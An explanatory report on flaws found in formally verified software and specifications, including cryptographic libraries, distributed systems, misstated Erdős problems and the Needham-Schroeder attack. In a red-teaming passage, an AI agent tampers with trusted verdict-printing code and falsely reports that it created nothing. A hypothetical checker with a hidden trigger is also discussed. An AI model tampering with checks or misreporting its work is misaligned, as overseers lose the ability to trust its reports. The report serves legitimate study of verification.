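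Of the 16 bugs found, 11 were in or around the "shim", a thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved code to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim, for instance, saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost the data. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its shim sent updates by a method that can lose or repeat packets, so a repeated packet could overwrite new data with old. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang.

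One of the eleven flaws is hard to attribute to the shim. If a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the server helping it catch up ran out of memory and crashed. The function that crashed came from proved code, but the proof did not cover how much memory the function would need.

Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require that a repeated request take effect only once. The program did guard against repeats, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the guard by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew about the gap and that their definition of correctness did not include this property, and they added a comment to the code saying so. The other bug was in an example application for Chapar, where a check could never fail because the condition it tested was always true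 at that point.

The last three bugs were in the checking tools. IronFleet's build program stopped reading the verifier's output at the line that counted errors, so it missed a later line showing that the prover had crashed. After such a crash, it would accept any program, even one that asserted something false. IronFleet also came with incompatible files that caused this kind of crash. In another tool, interrupting a run produced a message that the files had passed. None of these bugs was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

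Fonseca and colleagues also searched for mistakes in how the three systems carried out their protocols, and found none. They then read a year of bug reports for four established systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs in this sample, 12 were protocol bugs, and each system had at least one. They warn against comparing the totals for the two groups, because the unproved systems have many more features and users. Comparing the protocol code alone is more reasonable, and there the proofs seem to have helped. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved parts of the three, also had no shim bugs.

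They suggest this is because one mistake is enough to make ordinary code fail, while proved code fails to meet its requirements only if a mistake in the code is hidden by a matching mistake in the specification or the tools.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries

The most heated dispute about proved software concerns libcrux and hpke-rs, cryptographic libraries made by the company Cryspen. libcrux includes ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a method for signing messages, both designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The messaging app Signal uses its ML-KEM code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in the libraries, 11 of them new. Nine of the 13 were in unproved code, and four were in the formal specifications and proofs.

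Some of the nine were serious. According to Kobeissi, a mistake about byte order caused real decryption failures in Signal. *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), published by Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, describes a counter in hpke-rs that returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so hpke-rs reuses numbers that must never repeat. Another bug, in a substitute for a missing processor instruction, produced different keys from the same starting data on different computers. Others mattered much less. One reduced the number of possible keys from $2^{256}$ to $2^{251}$, which is still far too many for anyone to search.

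One of the nine was in the code that checks ML-DSA signatures. The numbers in a valid signature must be below a limit, which is 130,994 in the smallest version of ML-DSA. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) explains that libcrux used 262,066 instead because a programmer had doubled one constant. The signature format cannot hold a number above 131,072, so the check could never reject anything. The signing code uses the right limit and would not produce an invalid signature, but a dishonest signer could. RustSec (2026), a database of security advisories, confirms that libcrux accepted signatures that a correct program would reject.

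The proofs could not have caught this flaw. Cryspen had marked 27 parts of its ML-DSA code for verification, including the basic arithmetic. But the code that combines these parts to sign messages and check signatures was on a separate list, for code whose claims the build system accepted without checking.

### The library maker's account

In February 2026, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the proofs apply only to the verified modules. Users must trust the compiler, the system libraries, the proof tools and all the unproved code, and Cryspen does not prove that the compiled program is safe from attacks that measure its running time. Bhargavan also says that libcrux is at an early stage and that people should talk to the developers before relying on it.

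He gives a longer record for HACL*, an older library that he helped build and that Firefox and Linux use. It consists of about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified source, plus 1,800 lines of unproved connecting code. In nine years, its developers twice found bugs in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unproved lines, although these make up little more than 1% of the total. These are his own figures, but they fit what outsiders found in CompCert and Verdi.

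Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. The same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reported three mistakes in libcrux's specifications and proofs.

### One wrong constant, step by step

ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328, the remainders after division by $q = 3329$. To keep messages short, the sender compresses some of these numbers to $d$ bits, and the receiver turns each compressed value $y$ back into an approximation of the original. The official standard defines this as

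$$\mathrm{Decompress}_d(y) = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{q\,y}{2^d}\right).$$

Whole-number division on a computer drops the fraction, so it always rounds down. To round to the nearest whole number instead, programmers add half the divisor first. The divisor here is $2^d$, and half of that is $2^{d-1}$, so the correct formula is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{q\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor.$$

The specification had 1,664 where it should have had $2^{d-1}$. The number is correct in the compression formula just above it in the file, where the divisor is 3,329 and 1,664 is half of that, rounded down. Whoever wrote the specification seems to have used it in both places.

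For $d = 1$ and $y = 1$, the correct formula gives $(3329 + 1)/2 = 1665$, but the specification gives $(3329 + 1664)/2$, which rounds down to 2496. For $y = 0$, the answer should be 0, but the specification gives 832.

The specification and the standard disagree on every input when $d$ is 1, 4, 5 or 10 bits. When $d$ is 11, they disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, because the extra 640 in the numerator is less than the divisor of 2,048. Symbolic Software incorrectly says that they disagree on every input for all five values of $d$ that ML-KEM uses.

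The program itself used the right constant, so the mistake in the specification did not affect any users. Because the program and the specification give different answers, an attempt to prove that they matched would have failed and drawn attention to the mistake. But the build system was set to accept that module without checking it, and the wrong constant stayed in place for 18 months. Cryspen's status page listed the module as fully verified.

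Symbolic Software argues that even finished proofs would only have shown that the program was correct according to the wrong definition. That would be true only if the program had contained the same mistake as the definition. Fonseca and colleagues warn about such matching mistakes.

The other three mistakes did not affect the running program either. The specification for ML-KEM encryption left out a mathematical step that the program performs correctly. A proof included the false supporting statement that numbers up to 4,095 fit in a single bit. Its author had apparently copied it from the one-bit case, and the build system skipped the check by default because it was slow. Bhargavan says Cryspen accepts a change only after all the code passes verification, but Symbolic Software found no automated run with this check switched on.

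The fourth mistake was in the description of a processor instruction that multiplies $x$ by $y$. The description multiplied $x$ by itself. The solver never used this description, because the proofs relied on a separate list of unproved statements about the instruction, which described multiplication correctly. Symbolic Software calls all proofs built on this file unsound. This is logically correct, because the description and the list contradict each other, but a proof that used only the correct statements may still have reached a true conclusion.

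Kobeissi is not neutral, since his firm's posts are openly hostile to Cryspen and it released a competitor to hpke-rs in May 2026. But the bugs are real. Cryspen fixed both of the new ML-DSA bugs in the running code in March 2026. Flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that takes Kobeissi's side, quotes Bhargavan as telling a reporter that "we did not do great with these advisories". Kobeissi also found the same types of gap in Amazon's verified cryptographic code. He thought the two projects differed mainly in how well they documented what they had proved and whether they routinely ran the proofs.

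### Five libraries compared

*Roughly one in twelve*, a 2026 post, reports a better result for libcrux. It ran five ML-KEM libraries on the same inputs and compared the results. Two of the libraries, libcrux and mlkem-native, have formal proofs for some of their code, and neither disagreed with the others in about 181 million comparisons. The tests also covered every input to the compression and decompression functions, including the function whose specification had the wrong constant.

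Two of the three libraries without proofs had a minor defect. CIRCL, from the internet company Cloudflare, accepted private keys containing numbers above 3,328, which the standard forbids. Google's BoringSSL did not check a stored fingerprint in private keys, a defect that was found by reading the code. Attackers had no practical way to exploit either defect. The third library, which comes with the programming language Go, had no defects.

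The proofs deserve little credit for this difference, because both defects were in code that reads keys, and libcrux's proofs do not cover that part of the C code that Signal uses. Each of the seven test programs also ran for only three minutes, and comparing the five libraries would miss any mistake they all shared.

### Proofs about a translated program

A tool called hax translates the Rust code that programmers write into F*, a language for writing proofs. Cryspen's proofs are about this translation rather than the original code. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, looks for differences between the two. The translation has 35 steps, and nobody has proved that they preserve the program's meaning.

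He wrote five small programs to demonstrate the problem. In one, a number that grows too large stops the program with an error in the translation but silently wraps round in the finished product, as in Bloch's binary search. In another, the programmer gives the prover a false assumption, after which it will accept anything. In a third, the prover treats an operation as rotating the bits of a number by an unspecified amount, so it would accept a broken version of the cipher ChaCha20 that rotates by the wrong amounts.

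According to Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade*, all three of these programs passed full verification. The other two used loops that the prover could prove nothing about, and they failed for an unrelated reason. The post credits hax on simpler code, where the prover did reject a function that broke its specification.

Kobeissi built these examples to make a point rather than finding them in Cryspen's products, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does. His claim that ordinary tests would miss the gaps is true of the programs he wrote, but the broken ChaCha20 would fail the standard tests because its output would be different.

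### A zero-knowledge protocol that leaked

In a zero-knowledge protocol, one party proves to another that a statement is true without revealing the witness, the secret that shows why it is true. For example, someone might prove that they know a password without revealing it.

Researchers wrote such a protocol in EasyCrypt, a tool for machine-checked proofs in cryptography, and generated a working program from it in 2023. They said the program was sound and kept the secret. In *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025) found that the program was unsound and did not keep the secret. Pereira was one of the original researchers, so he was partly auditing his own work.

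The soundness proof was wrong, and an attacker could make an honest verifier accept a false statement. The formal definition of zero knowledge was too weak to prevent the verifier from recovering the secret. Oechsner and colleagues also found a gap in an earlier pen-and-paper proof that the EasyCrypt version relied on. Under some readings of the protocol, this gap could let a dishonest verifier learn the secret.

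These flaws were worse than the ones in Cryspen's specifications because the program inherited them. Cryspen's ML-KEM specification had a wrong constant, but the program was correct, and its designers had a detailed official standard to follow. Here the program came from the same formal model as the proofs, so there was no separate version to check it against.

### A compression program under attack

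lean-zip, the compression program proved in Lean, got a much shorter but more intense test in 2026. The tester, writing on kirancodes.me, removed all the theorems and documentation and gave the remaining code to an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude. He did not tell it that the code had been verified, in case it gave up too soon. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, nearly 106 million runs in all, and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on similar programs.

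It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. Besides the crash in the unproved part that reads ZIP headers, it found a bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. To create an array of $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24 + n$ bytes of memory. If $n$ is $2^{64}-1$, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes. Every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026 had this bug. Proofs in Lean assume that the runtime works correctly, so they could not have revealed it.

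The clean result for lean-zip's own code is impressive, but it is better evidence about Lean than about lean-zip's theorems. The fuzzers mostly looked for crashes and memory errors, most of which Lean itself prevents, whereas the main theorem is about recovering the original data.

### What the counts show

The table sorts the 42 flaws with a known location by where each would need fixing. It leaves out Kobeissi's five demonstration programs and a few CompCert crashes that Yang and colleagues did not trace to a particular part.

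| System | Unproved code | Specification, model or written proof | Assumptions | Checking tools, or checks not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero-knowledge protocol | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| lean-zip | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 9 | 3 | 4 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Most of the shim bugs could also count as false assumptions, because the proofs assumed that the shim worked. The false statement about one-bit numbers is in the last column because running the check would have exposed it. The table has no column for the fifth place where a flaw can occur, the way people use a result, because such a flaw usually adds to another one. For example, a missing check in unproved code is more dangerous when the word "verified" appears on the status page.

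On these figures, most of the risk was at the boundary of what people had proved. All 26 implementation flaws were in code without a completed proof. Comparisons within a single system show the same pattern, and are better evidence than the totals because the same people built and tested both parts. CompCert had wrong-code bugs in its unproved front end but none in its proved middle end, and the three distributed systems had bugs in their shims but none in their protocols.

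But the totals partly reflect where people looked. Kobeissi began with a company whose library had already failed in public, and he paid special attention to modules that the build system skipped. No one has tested a random sample of proved software. Fuzzing also favours flaws in running code, since a fuzzer can crash a program but not a specification. People found most of the specification flaws by reading the specification, which takes longer and needs more expertise than fuzzing.

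Most of the flaws in unproved code could make a program crash, lose data or accept something it should reject. The specification flaws in IronFleet, Chapar and libcrux did not affect the running programs. They would have mattered only if someone had later made a matching mistake in the code. The assembler caught the specification flaws in CompCert. The flaws in the zero-knowledge protocol, however, defeated the purpose of the program.

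Yang and colleagues could rely on the C standard, and anyone who doubts a formula for ML-KEM can check it against the official document. No such document defines when an AI system is honest or its advice harmless, so someone who specifies an AI oversight protocol has to write the definition as well as the proof, as the designers of the zero-knowledge protocol did.

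## How can a specification be checked for mistakes?

People can test a specification in many of the ways they test a program. They can ask someone else to read it, try examples on it, plant errors, or compare it with a system that already works. These methods catch different mistakes. Philipp used most of them in one project, published in November 2026.

### What people read and what AI agents wrote

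Philipp's project deals with solvers, programs that look for values satisfying a list of logical conditions. If a solver finds such values, anyone can check them. If it returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such values exist, there are no values to check. Security engineers often depend on this result, for example to show that an attacker has no way into a network. Philipp therefore had solvers produce certificates, step-by-step proofs of their answers, and had separate programs check the certificates.

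AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, including about 87,000 lines of checkers in Rust and 45,000 lines in the proof language Isabelle. Nobody reviewed the code or proofs by hand. People reviewed only the specifications, which come to about 2,500 lines of Isabelle and a similar number that restate them for the Rust checkers. For a formula $F$ and a certificate $P$, the simplest specification is

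$$\mathrm{accept}(F,P) \;\Rightarrow\; F \text{ is unsatisfiable}.$$

After review, Philipp froze each specification so that the agents could not weaken it to make a proof easier. Freezing a specification does not correct mistakes already in it.

### Independent review

One of the specifications describes an internal language of Verus, the tool that verified the Rust checkers. AI agents that had not written the specification reviewed it six times, and it failed four of the reviews. Each time, the project's own validator had reported complete success. In the fourth review, an agent wrote a file with an unusual symbol that two trusted programs read differently, and the system certified a false result.

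Philipp considers this the best evidence for his approach, and it is also a good reason to ask reviewers for a counterexample instead of an opinion. But nearly all the agents ran the same model, so a reviewer could easily miss the same mistakes as the writer.

*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (Farchi, 2026) describes a mistake that a proof could not have revealed. A language model wrote a formal specification for transfers between bank accounts, and Farchi wanted to know that transfers never create or destroy money. The proof is easy because a transfer of $f$ takes $f$ from one account and adds it to another, so the new total is the old total $- f + f$. On review, Farchi noticed that the specification named the two users but never required the accounts to belong to them, so someone could have moved money out of a stranger's account. The proof still went through because such a transfer would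 not change the total.

Even the corrected version doesn't require the two accounts to be different. If they were the same, its rules would give that account two different new balances. Reviewers miss mistakes they don't think to look for, and Farchi was looking at ownership.

### Expected consequences and must-reject examples

A more systematic method is to prove small facts about the specification itself. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues illustrate this method with the sorting specification that requires only an ordered output. Suppose the input is 42, 1, 500 and the output is 42, 500. The output is in order but is missing the 1, so a good specification should reject it. The tester asks a prover to show that the specification rejects this output, and the proof fails.

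A failed proof can also mean that the prover stopped too soon. The tester therefore tries to prove that the specification allows 42, 500. This proof succeeds, which confirms that the specification accepts a wrong answer. Examples that a specification must accept catch the reverse mistake, where it rejects correct answers. For instance, a specification that required the output to be identical to the input would reject the correct answer for any unsorted list.

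These small proofs take little work. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 of them for five small specifications, and 49 needed no help from a person. The other 21 needed an average of 1.7 extra lines.

Goldweber and colleagues also tried the method on QBFT, a protocol that lets computers in a blockchain network agree on the next block even if some of them are dishonest. Its specification describes what a dishonest computer can do. One test showed that, under this description, a dishonest computer could not forward certain signed data it had received, although a real one could. When the researchers removed this restriction, the safety proof failed, and they found a concrete way to break the protocol's safety property.

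That attack was possible because of a mistake in the other direction. The specification let the attacker use honest computers' signatures that it had never received. The specification also didn't fully describe how an honest computer creates a new block. The original proof had passed because the mistakes cancelled out. A specification for an AI oversight protocol also has to describe what a dishonest AI system can do, and it could contain mistakes in the same two directions.

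Proving consequences can also make a long specification easier to review. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes directing AI agents that built a verified compiler and a processor design. For each specification $S$, the agents also had to write a simpler statement $S'$ and a machine-checked proof that $S \Rightarrow S'$. A reader who only wants to know whether $S'$ is true can ignore the details of $S$. However, a reader cannot learn from $S'$ what $S$ leaves out. To find such omissions, Hickey writes the objective in plain English and has an agent look for contradictions and missing cases before any formal work starts.

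### Requirements that are trivially true

Requirements that are vacuously true, like the ordering condition for an empty list, can be hard to spot. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) gives an example from a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, which Google DeepMind runs with outside contributors. One contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as $3x^2 + x + 5$. The definition required the coefficient of every power of $x$ to be odd, but the coefficients above a polynomial's highest power are all zero, which is even. No polynomial could meet the definition, so any statement about all such polynomials would have been true. The corrected definition only covers powers up to the highest one that occurs.

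Software can find some of these mistakes without proving anything. Goldweber and colleagues wrote a tool of about 300 lines that checks whether a specification's conditions mention the program's inputs and constrain its outputs. It led them to five mistakes in three verified systems. One system, an Amazon encryption library, had a specification that would have accepted an encryption function that always returned a single zero byte. The real function appeared to be correct, but the proof did not guarantee it.

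This checker would flag the sorting specification because its condition never mentions the input list. A language model satisfied the specification for sorting and removing duplicates by returning an empty list. The checker would probably miss that flaw because the specification mentions both the input and output lists.

### Planting errors

When verification misses an error planted by mutation testing, the specification may not cover the part of the program that changed. Philipp made 500 small changes to verified code. Eight did not compile, and verification caught 396 of the other 492, or about 80%. An AI agent then sorted the 96 it missed, mostly by reading the code.

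| Effect of the surviving change | Number |
|---|---|
| The checker rejected more certificates than it should | 32 |
| It altered code that reads certificates, whose output a proved part checks anyway | 25 |
| It altered an example function with a loose specification or none | 19 |
| It made no difference to behaviour | 10 |
| It altered how the program reports its verdict | 5 |
| It altered a starting state that the specification leaves open | 5 |

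None of the survivors revealed a bug in how Verus generates its proof conditions. In 61 cases, the change affected something the specification did not constrain. The five changes to reporting, and six that Philipp's project had written by hand, led to the extended proof about printed verdicts.

Larger samples give similar rates. *MutDafny* (2025) reports that the specifications of 794 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, caught 82% of planted errors on average. Interpreting the errors that go uncaught is harder. Of 284 examined closely, 77 pointed to weak specifications, 50 were unclear, and 157, more than half, were false alarms because they made no difference to what the program did.

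*DafnyCert* (2026) describes a way to filter these out. For a program $M$ with specification $S$, the tool looks for an altered program $M'$ and an allowed input $x_0$ such that

$$M' \text{ meets } S \quad\text{and}\quad M'(x_0) \ne M(x_0).$$

A pair like this proves that the specification allows two different answers, which is not always a mistake. For example, a route planner's specification may rightly accept any of several equally short routes.

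Goldweber and colleagues changed the specification instead. They made it slightly stricter and ran the original proof again. If the proof still passed, the program was doing something that the original specification did not require, and a person had to decide whether it should. The proof still passed for 61 changes, 13 of which they judged to be false alarms. The method led them to two real mistakes, one of them in a verified file server called daisy-nfsd.

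### A checker that rejects everything

The 32 changes that made Philipp's checkers too strict survived because the specifications require only soundness. The simplest specification, given above, never requires the checker to accept a certificate, so a program that rejects every certificate satisfies it.

To rule this out, the specification would also need a completeness condition:

$$P \text{ is a valid certificate for } F \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{accept}(F,P).$$

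Without it, someone could write a checker that works normally but rejects valid certificates when its input contains a secret trigger. The soundness proof would still pass. Only 14 worked examples and the project's benchmarks could catch the flaw, and they would miss a well-chosen trigger. Philipp did not build such a checker, but the argument relies only on the wording of the theorem. He adds that a checker could also leak its input, since the theorem does not forbid that either.

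Philipp left completeness out on purpose, because a checker that wrongly rejects a certificate makes the system less useful but never lets a false answer through. In other systems, refusing to work is a failure. The mistake in daisy-nfsd, which its developers already knew about, was that a server could answer certain requests with an error every time and still meet its specification. Similarly, a chatbot filter that blocks every request would meet a specification that requires only that no harmful request gets through.

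### Comparison with other systems

When a specification describes something that already exists, people can check it by comparing the two. Philipp's project specified the rules of answer-set programming, a way of describing a problem so that a solver can find all its solutions. The proof assistant Isabelle computed the solutions to 958 small test programs from the specification, and they matched the results from clingo, a widely used solver, in every case. This kind of test can reveal where the specification's writer misunderstood the rules, unless clingo contains the same mistake.

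Official standards can also be wrong. Philipp found a misplaced bracket in one of the definitions of the standard language for solver queries. Taken literally, that definition gives different results from the solver z3 on 12,867 inputs. His specifications follow what the standard's writers seem to have meant.

The project also compared its checkers and existing tools with one another, and found serious defects in the existing tools. Three proof checkers accepted "proofs" that a formula had no solution when it had one. One of them, drat-trim, read −010 as −8 because it treated the leading zero as base-eight notation, as some programming languages do.

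Five solvers also had defects. For example, z3 had to find a set $B$ of numbers from 0 to 3 that contains 0 and for which $B \cup B$ has four members. The set of all four numbers works, but z3 reported that no such set exists. Clingo's solving engine, clasp, sometimes reported the wrong best solution. Philipp reported the new defects on 18 November, and within three days the maintainers of clasp had fixed both of its defects and the maintainers of z3 had fixed two of its three.

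The defect in a solver called Sundance is closest to a specification flaw. Users can add a condition to a query and later withdraw it, but Sundance ignored the withdrawals, so it produced a correct proof about the wrong problem. Philipp's checker accepted the proof because it had received the same wrong problem. Philipp concludes that a checker must read the user's original query directly.

### A second specification

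If two people specify the same thing separately, any disagreement shows that at least one of them made a mistake. Philipp's project had two checkers for most types of certificate. One pair agreed on all 14,555 test cases, including about 3,200 certificates that both had to reject. But the comparison also found six differences in how the two checkers read their input files, so the project wrote one precise definition of the file format.

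But the Rust specifications are line-by-line copies of the Isabelle ones, so comparing the two catches little besides copying mistakes. If the Isabelle version specifies the wrong thing, so does the copy. De Millo and colleagues insisted in 1979 that the two sides of a comparison need independent origins.

Mathematicians can make a specification more independent of the proof it will be used to check by publishing the specification first. *Formal Conjectures* publishes formal statements of open problems before anyone has solved them. When OpenAI announced a proof that fluid flow can "blow up" under an outside force, the formal version used the collection's existing statement, changing only things such as notation. The people who wrote the statement did not know what the proof would look like, so they could not have adjusted the statement to suit it.

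### Attacks on the process

These checks are useful only if people run them and nobody alters the specification afterwards. Philipp first asked AI agents to deceive the project's safeguards. One agent changed the trusted code that prints a verdict, then reported that it had created nothing. After that, the agents' own safety rules made them refuse or stop. Philipp then switched to a fixed list of planted defects.

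The proved tools rejected all five false certificates and all 39 attacks on the step that turns programs into solver queries, but the surrounding process accepted 14 of 17 planted defects. Philipp identified six gaps from these results and a search of the project's own rules. The protection of frozen specifications was incomplete, and the scan for skipped proofs had two blind spots. Nothing flagged tests that could never fail, one important validation step was optional, and the code that prints verdicts was open to tampering.

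After repairs, the project stopped every defect on the list, though Philipp says this does not show that it would stop a new one. Philipp's specifications were sound enough to stop false certificates, but whether they were applied depended on ordinary, unproved tools. Kobeissi found a similar problem at Cryspen, where the build system had skipped some of the proofs.

### A misstated Erdős problem

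Mathematicians have lately had a great deal of practice with wrong specifications, because AI systems now attack published problems in large numbers and prove exactly what the formal statement says. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, many of them in short notes. Problem 728 asks about factorials, where $n!$ means $1 \times 2 \times \dots \times n$. The first formal version in *Formal Conjectures* asked whether, for all positive numbers $\varepsilon$ and $C$, there are whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n \ge 1$ such that $a$ and $b$ are both greater than $\varepsilon n$,

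$$a!\,b! \text{ divides } n!\,(a+b-n)!, \quad\text{and}\quad a+b > n + C\log n.$$

This is easy to solve with $n = 1$, $b = a+1$ and any $a$ larger than $\varepsilon$. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the last condition reduces to $a+b > 1$. Since $a+b-n = 2a$, the question is whether $a!\,(a+1)!$ divides $(2a)!$. It always does, and the quotient is a Catalan number. For $a = 3$, it is $720/(6 \times 24) = 5$. The answer is therefore yes for every $\varepsilon$ and $C$, but we learn nothing about the problem Erdős had in mind.

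Ruling out $n = 1$ would not have been enough. If $\varepsilon$ is less than 1, $a$ can equal $n$. Both sides of the division are then $n!\,b!$, so the division works for any $b$, and $b$ can be as large as the last condition requires.

What the statement lacked was an upper limit. The interesting question is whether $a+b$ can be only slightly larger than $n$. The corrected version considers small values of $\varepsilon$ and requires, for every $C' > C$,

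$$n + C\log n < a+b < n + C'\log n.$$

The revised statement rules out both shortcuts. If $n = 1$, $a+b$ would have to be both greater than 1 and less than 1. If $a = n$, $b$ would have to be greater than $\varepsilon n$ but less than $C'\log n$, which is impossible when $C'$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$.

According to *Formal Conjectures*, the limit was missing from both the source and the Lean version, so a reviewer who compared the two line by line would have found no difference. To notice the omission, a reviewer had to know what would make the problem interesting.

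In January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, had proved a problem posed by Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains that the problem was still vague at the time, so it was unclear whether Erdős had meant the version that the proof settled. The paper counts the problem as fully solved by AI after further work, and a search found no earlier human solution.

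Something similar had happened with problem 124 a few weeks before. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that the problem followed from a known result because Erdős had left out a key condition. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, wrote in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a forum thread started by Nguyễn (2025), that Aristotle had solved the easier of two versions and that its proof seemed to have no bearing on the harder one. According to John Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof of problem 480 that depended on an error in the formal statement.

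Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 misstatements. They introduced 252 of these when they translated problems into Lean, for example by forgetting that Lean counts zero as a natural number. Another 23 came from unstated conventions in the source, and 16 from mistakes in the source.

AI provers are now one of the better ways to find such errors. Google DeepMind regularly runs its prover AlphaProof on the collection, trying both to prove and to disprove each statement, and most of the proofs and disproofs it finds turn out to reveal misstatements. A very short proof of a famous problem is a reason to check whether the problem was stated correctly.

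Human authors can take similar precautions. In *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, Alexeev and Mixon (2025) found that an existing Lean statement of Erdős problem 707 accidentally allowed a modulus of zero. ChatGPT wrote their Lean proof, but they checked the statement themselves and proved several facts that should follow if the statement was right.

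### How much doubt remains?

De Millo and colleagues pointed out that no proof establishes that a formal specification matches what a person wants. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, adds that no algorithm can ensure this match. Writing the intention down formally would produce another specification, which could also be wrong.

Tests and reviews can still reduce the doubt, and a few studies have measured what they find. Goldweber and colleagues detected every mistake they had planted in their five small specifications, although they knew what the mistakes were when they chose the tests. More persuasively, they found ten mistakes in six verified systems written by others, and the developers confirmed all ten. Five came from the simple check of inputs and outputs, which flagged one outright and led to each of the others within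 an hour. Three came from the small proofs and two from the altered specifications, usually with more work.

Random testing is also promising. Sergey reports in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* that random testing flagged about 10% of the human-written specifications in well-known benchmarks as too weak.

These counts of mistakes found don't show what share of all mistakes a method removes. The earlier risk calculation assumed that a separate check would catch nine in ten important mistakes. That figure is still a guess for real specifications, and it would be optimistic if the writer and the checker were copies of the same model.

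*Formal Conjectures* comes closest to measuring how many mistakes remain after careful review. Experts have to approve every statement in the collection, but an audit of 100 randomly chosen statements found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, and four could not be proved as written. The other three were weaker than intended, so an AI system could have proved them and appeared to have solved the real problem.

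## Which flaws has formal analysis found that testing had missed?

Even a specification that contains mistakes can help people find flaws. A proof may mean little if the specification is wrong, but anyone can check a counterexample, which is a specific run in which the system fails. Formal analysis has found counterexamples for a security protocol published 17 years earlier, a famous network protocol whose designers said they could prove it correct, and an Amazon database that had already been extensively tested. It has also exposed problems in ideas for controlling AI systems before anyone could test them.

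### A security protocol from 1978

In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two users of a computer network confirm each other's identity. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a secret key, which only that user can use to decrypt it. Below, $\{m\}_{K_A}$ means a message $m$ encrypted with A's public key. Each user also makes up a nonce, a random number for use in one run only. Once A and B have each other's public keys, they exchange three messages:

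$$\begin{aligned}
1.\quad & A \to B:\ \{N_A, A\}_{K_B}\\
2.\quad & B \to A:\ \{N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}\\
3.\quad & A \to B:\ \{N_B\}_{K_B}
\end{aligned}$$

Only B can read the first message, so when $N_A$ comes back, A concludes that B is there. Only A can read the second message, so when $N_B$ comes back, B concludes that he is talking to A.

Lowe (1995) showed in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* that B's conclusion can be false. The attack needs an intruder, I, who is also an ordinary user of the network, and begins when A chooses to contact I.

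| Sender and receiver | Message | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A to I | $\{N_A, A\}_{K_I}$ | A starts a normal session with the intruder, who reads $N_A$. |
| I to B, posing as A | $\{N_A, A\}_{K_B}$ | The intruder starts a second session with B in A's name. |
| B to A, intercepted by I | $\{N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$ | B replies, but the intruder cannot read the reply. |
| I to A | $\{N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$ | The intruder passes it on unchanged, and A takes it for I's own reply. |
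| A to I | $\{N_B\}_{K_I}$ | A decrypts $N_B$ and sends it to the intruder, who can now read it. |
| I to B, posing as A | $\{N_B\}_{K_B}$ | B gets the right answer and believes he is talking to A. |

The intruder now knows both nonces, which some researchers had suggested using as proof of identity in later messages. If B is a bank, the intruder can include the nonces in an order to move £1,000 out of A's account. Adding B's name to the second message, making it $\{B, N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$, prevents the attack. A expects a reply from the intruder, so she would see the wrong name and stop.

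Ordinary tests would not have revealed the flaw, because the protocol works correctly whenever every participant is honest. Experts had missed it too, and one group had published a proof of the protocol, a proof Lowe calls incorrect.

*Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* describes how Lowe found the attack with a model checker, a program that explores every state a model of a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated property. Lowe's model had two participants, A and B, and an intruder who could intercept, replay and invent messages but could not break the encryption. He first checked that A would complete a session with B only if B had taken part, and this property held. The second property was that B would complete a session with A only if A had been trying to reach B. It failed, and the model checker printed the run that broke it. Such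 checks usually took less than two minutes.

An automated search found the flaw, but only because Lowe had chosen the right model and properties to check. If his model had treated every registered user as honest, it would have excluded the attack, which starts when A contacts a dishonest user. The protocol would also have passed the check if he had specified only the first property.

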